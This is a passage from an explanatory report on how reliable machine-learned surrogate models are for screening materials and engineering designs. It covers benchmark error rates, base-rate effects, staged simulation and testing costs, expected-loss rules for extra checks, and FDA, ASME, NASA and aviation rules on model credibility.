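One of the best models in the 2025 paper, EquiformerV2 + DeNS, had an average error of 0.036 eV per atom. If its errors followed a normal distribution, a crystal 0.2 eV above the stability threshold would almost never pass, but one 0.02 eV above it would pass about a third of the time. Over the whole test set, 23 per cent of the crystals that passed were unstable. Riebesell and colleagues use the term "triangle of peril" for the region of their plot where the average error exceeds the distance to the threshold.

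A model with a smaller average error can produce a higher share of false accepts. An older network, CGCNN, had an average error of 0.138 eV, and 56 per cent of the crystals it accepted were unstable. A modified version reduced the error to 0.113 eV, but 61 per cent of the crystals it accepted were unstable. The modified network's predictions cluster more tightly around zero, where a small error is enough to change whether a crystal is accepted.

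The errors are also biased towards false accepts. All the models were more likely to accept a crystal 0.2 eV above the stability threshold than to reject one 0.2 eV below it. Riebesell and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contain unusually many stable materials. Engineering companies might create the same bias if they mostly simulate designs they expect to work.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, the leading model on Matbench Discovery, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, had an average error of 0.017 eV, and only 7 per cent of the crystals it passed were unstable. But a low average can still include rare large errors. According to Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, a slightly older model, eSEN-30M-OAM, has an average error of 0.018 eV and a root-mean-square error of 0.067 eV. The second figure is 3.7 times the first, but would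 be only 1.25 times as large if the errors were normally distributed. A few very large errors must account for the difference, and they can cause the model to pass crystals that are far from stable.

These figures measure agreement with DFT, not with experiments. Riebesell and colleagues warn that DFT searches can also impose an artificial order on a crystal's atoms, the problem the A-Lab's critics raised.

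### When good designs are rare

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 candidate designs are good, and that a surrogate accepts 95 per cent of good designs and 1 per cent of bad ones. It accepts 95 good designs and 999 bad ones, 1,094 in total. Only 8.7 per cent of the accepted designs are good, even though 99 per cent of the surrogate's classifications are correct. Rejecting every candidate would be correct 99.9 per cent of the time.

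In general,

share of accepted designs that are good = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of candidates that are good, t the share of good designs that pass and f the share of bad designs that pass.

This surrogate is valuable for screening because it cuts the designs that need a closer look from 100,000 to 1,094 and wrongly rejects only five good ones. But passing the screen is not enough reason to accept a design, because a design that passes is still about ten times as likely to be bad as good.

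Passing all the good designs would barely help, since the share of accepted designs that are good would rise only to 9.1 per cent. Reducing f has a much larger effect, but f would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent for 99 per cent of accepted designs to be good. Engineers would need around 300,000 designs already known to be bad to show that f is this low. If none of n bad designs passes, they can be 95 per cent confident that f is below about 3/n.

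The same calculation applies to the Matbench Discovery leader. Its scores imply that it passes about 94 per cent of stable crystals and 1.26 per cent of unstable ones. These rates give good results on the benchmark because 15 per cent of the test crystals are stable. If only 1 per cent of candidates were stable, 43 per cent of those it passed would be stable. If 0.1 per cent were stable, that share would fall to 7 per cent. The pass rates would also change if the new candidates lay closer to the stability threshold or further from it.

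Riebesell and colleagues expect the share of undiscovered stable crystals to fall as databases fill up. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) similarly warned that earlier models' false positive rates, already 25 to 38 per cent, would be much higher in real searches for new materials.

### Screening, simulating and testing

Engineers can deal with a low base rate by checking designs in stages. They screen every candidate with the surrogate, run the solver on those that pass, and physically test those that pass both. The next table continues the example with invented costs. It assumes that the solver passes 95 per cent of the good designs it receives and 5 per cent of the bad ones, and that the physical test is always right.

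| Stage | Designs checked | Cost per design | Total cost | Good designs left | Bad designs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 100,000 | $0.01 | $1,000 | 95 | 999 |
| Solver | 1,094 | $100 | $109,400 | 90 | 50 |
| Physical test | 140 | $10,000 | $1.4 million | 90 | 0 |

The total is about $1.5 million, or nearly $17,000 for each good design. Building the surrogate from 1,000 solver runs would add about $100,000. Running the solver on every candidate would cost $10 million before any tests, and testing every candidate would cost $1 billion.

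The solver is worth running even though its results are not final. Without it, engineers would have to test all 1,094 designs that passed the surrogate, at a cost of $10.9 million. Spending $109,400 on the solver saves about $9.5 million on tests.

The solver may pass more than the assumed 5 per cent of the remaining bad designs, because a surrogate shares some of its solver's errors. If the solver passed 300 of the surrogate's 999 false accepts, engineers would have to test 390 designs at a cost of $3.9 million, and only 23 per cent of those designs would be good.

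Ranking the designs and checking the best predictions first helps when only a fixed number can be checked. Riebesell and colleagues looked at the 10,000 crystals that each model ranked as most stable. For EquiformerV2 + DeNS, about 97 per cent of these were stable, compared with 77 per cent of all the crystals it predicted to be stable. The best model also depends on how many designs can be checked. CHGNet, an older model, was more accurate than EquiformerV2 + DeNS on its few highest-ranked predictions but much less accurate overall.

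Ranking works less well if an AI designer has searched for high scores, because overestimation is worst among the designs with the best predicted scores (the optimizer's curse). The benchmark does not test this case, since its crystals were not optimized against the models that judged them.

### When to pay for another check

The decision about another check depends on what a wrong verdict would cost. Let q be the probability that a design is bad, given the evidence so far. Let L be the loss from accepting a bad design, V the loss from rejecting a good one and c the cost of the next check. Accepting the design now has an expected loss of qL, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − q)V. If the next check is always right, it is worth running when

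c < the smaller of qL and (1 − q)V

The next table applies this rule to designs that have passed both the surrogate and the solver. The physical test still costs $10,000, and a good design is worth $500,000.

| Good designs per 100,000 candidates | Share of solver-approved designs that are bad | Expected loss from accepting, if a failure costs $100,000 | Expected loss from accepting, if a failure costs $10 million |
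|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | $500 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | $5,200 | $520,000 |
| 100 | 36% | $36,000 | $3.6 million |
| 10 | 85% | $85,000 | $8.5 million |

Rejecting a design without a test has an expected loss of at least $76,000 in every row, so the choice is between accepting and testing. When a failure costs $100,000, engineers should accept solver-approved designs in the first two rows and test them in the last two. Spending on tests then rises from zero to about $16,000 per good design when 100 candidates are good, and to $65,000 when only 10 are. When a failure costs $10 million, a test is worthwhile in every row.

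Real tests sometimes pass bad designs. If 100 of the original candidates were good and the test in this example missed 1 per cent of the bad designs, about 0.55 per cent of the designs that passed all three stages would be bad. If each failure cost $10 million, the expected loss would be $55,000 per design, so a second, different $10,000 test would also be worthwhile. By the same rule, a very inexpensive early check, such as a residual check, is worthwhile even if it catches only a few bad designs.

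The hardest quantity to obtain is q for a particular design. Engineers could calculate it from the surrogate's uncertainty, but that estimate is least reliable for unfamiliar designs. Tangsali and colleagues recommend testing such uncertainty scores on cases chosen to be unfamiliar before using them to decide which designs need the solver.

Engineers can also measure q by testing a random sample of accepted designs. If all 300 designs in a sample are good, the share of bad designs among those accepted is probably below 1 per cent. But the result applies only to designs from the same source, so engineers would need a new sample for a new AI designer.

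False rejects are much harder to find this way. In the worked example, the surrogate rejected 98,906 designs, of which five were good. A random sample of 1,000 of them would contain, on average, 0.05 good designs. Engineers would do better to check the designs that narrowly failed.

### What regulators ask before a model replaces a test

Regulators make a similar calculation, usually without assigning a monetary cost to failure. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard known as V&V 40, covers physics-based models of medical devices. It requires stronger evidence for a model when it has more influence on the decision and when a wrong decision would do more harm.

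The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same idea to AI in a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft covers evidence about the safety, effectiveness and quality of drugs, but not drug discovery. It sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's context of use, meaning its exact role and what other evidence will be available.
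3. Assess the risk from the model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Two examples in the draft show how a model's risk depends on its context of use. In the first, a model's output alone determines which patients in a drug trial can go home instead of spending 24 hours under observation for a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequences of a mistake are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a manufacturer uses a model to check from images that vials contain enough of an injectable drug. A mistake could still be serious, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch. The model therefore has little influence, and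 the FDA rates the risk as medium.

By this reasoning, a surrogate needs much less supporting evidence when it screens designs before a solver run and a physical test than when it replaces the test.

NASA's broader rules are in its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the latest revision of a standard first issued in interim form in 2006, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers used a model called Crater to assess the damage from a piece of insulating foam hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the model. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers thought the model was overestimating it and discounted the result. Engineers may therefore dismiss even a correct warning from a model used outside its tested range, because they don't know how far to trust it.

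NASA-STD-7009B has 43 requirements and grades the evidence for a simulation from 0 to 4, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the software-testing company Validas. For the top grade in validation, all the simulation's outputs must agree well with data from the real system throughout its operation. A simulation of an unbuilt design can't earn that grade because no such data exist. Each project sets its own acceptance criteria, which a NASA technical authority must approve (NASA).

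In aviation, using calculations in place of tests is called certification by analysis. US rules for large aircraft allow a manufacturer to rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, it must run tests. The Federal Aviation Administration also accepts simulated crashes for some aircraft seats if the manufacturer has compared the simulation with physical tests. A surrogate might build a record of reliability on conventional wings, but that record wouldn't cover a wing that splits in two.

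### How learned surrogates fit the rules

The FDA's guidance on medical device simulations doesn't seem to fully cover learned surrogates. The agency published the final version in November 2023, and FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* states that it doesn't apply to standalone AI models. FDA slides about the guidance class a network trained on the results of a physics-based model as a "hybrid method", but FDA staff said in a webinar that the guidance covers only the physics-based components of hybrids. A company that used a surrogate to design a heart valve would therefore seem to have guidance for the solver that produced the training data, but not for the network.

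The 2025 draft does cover networks, and says its recommendations may also be relevant to devices used with drugs. It was still not final in mid-2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. In January 2026 the FDA published ten general principles for AI in drug development, written with the European Medicines Agency (FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*).

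Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have all left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority, but the departures make it harder to predict when final guidance will appear.

A committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is also working to address this gap by writing a credibility framework for machine-learned models, according to the conference abstract *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. The abstract lists the wide range of uses for such models as one of the main difficulties.

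### Whether the demands are too slow or too lax

Critics can argue that V&V 40, which dates from 2018, makes the process too slow. Applying the standard and documenting the results takes a lot of process and time, according to a presentation published by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation. The burden is heavier for surrogates, because developers may retrain them every few weeks and each new version can make different errors. The leading models can also change quickly. All ten at the top of the Matbench Discovery leaderboard in November 2026 had joined it that year.

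Too much testing also has drawbacks. In the first row of the escalation table, where a failure costs $100,000, a compulsory $10,000 test would prevent an average loss of only $500. In medicine, additional tests may involve animals or patients, and delay can keep a useful device from people who need it.

But a newer model isn't necessarily much better at the task that matters. On Matbench Discovery, the share of accepted crystals that were stable rose from 44 per cent for a 2022 model to 92.8 per cent for one added in March 2025. The leading model in November 2026 had reached only 93.1 per cent. Rapid turnover of models is therefore a reason to speed up re-evaluation, for example by rerunning a fixed set of tests automatically, rather than to skip it.

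Rules written for solvers may be too lax for networks. *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors* (Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues, 2025) argues that a physics-based model starts from established knowledge about which inputs determine the result. A network trained on patient data may lack an important input without anyone knowing, so good results at one hospital don't guarantee good results at another. The paper concludes that engineers can extend the existing methods to networks, but that the evidence applies only to the test sets used, so it recommends periodic retesting after a product goes on sale.

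Missing inputs are less of a concern for a surrogate trained on a solver. If the network receives every input the solver receives, no hidden input can affect the solver's answer, although the solver may still leave out something that matters in reality.

Being limited to the test sets is a more serious problem for surrogates. Viceconti and colleagues define a network's region of validity by the highest and lowest observed value of each input, and expect its error to stay acceptable for every combination of inputs inside that region. A company could meet this range requirement for all 38 parameters and still have no evidence about the combinations that an AI system proposes.

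Retesting after sale also comes too late for this purpose, because the AI designer can reach unfamiliar designs during its first search. It would be better to require tests of the surrogate on designs the AI designer has produced, with solver runs or physical tests as the reference. The FDA's draft allows this, since it ties the evidence to a specific context of use, and judging an optimizer's best designs is a different context from judging a random sample of ordinary ones.
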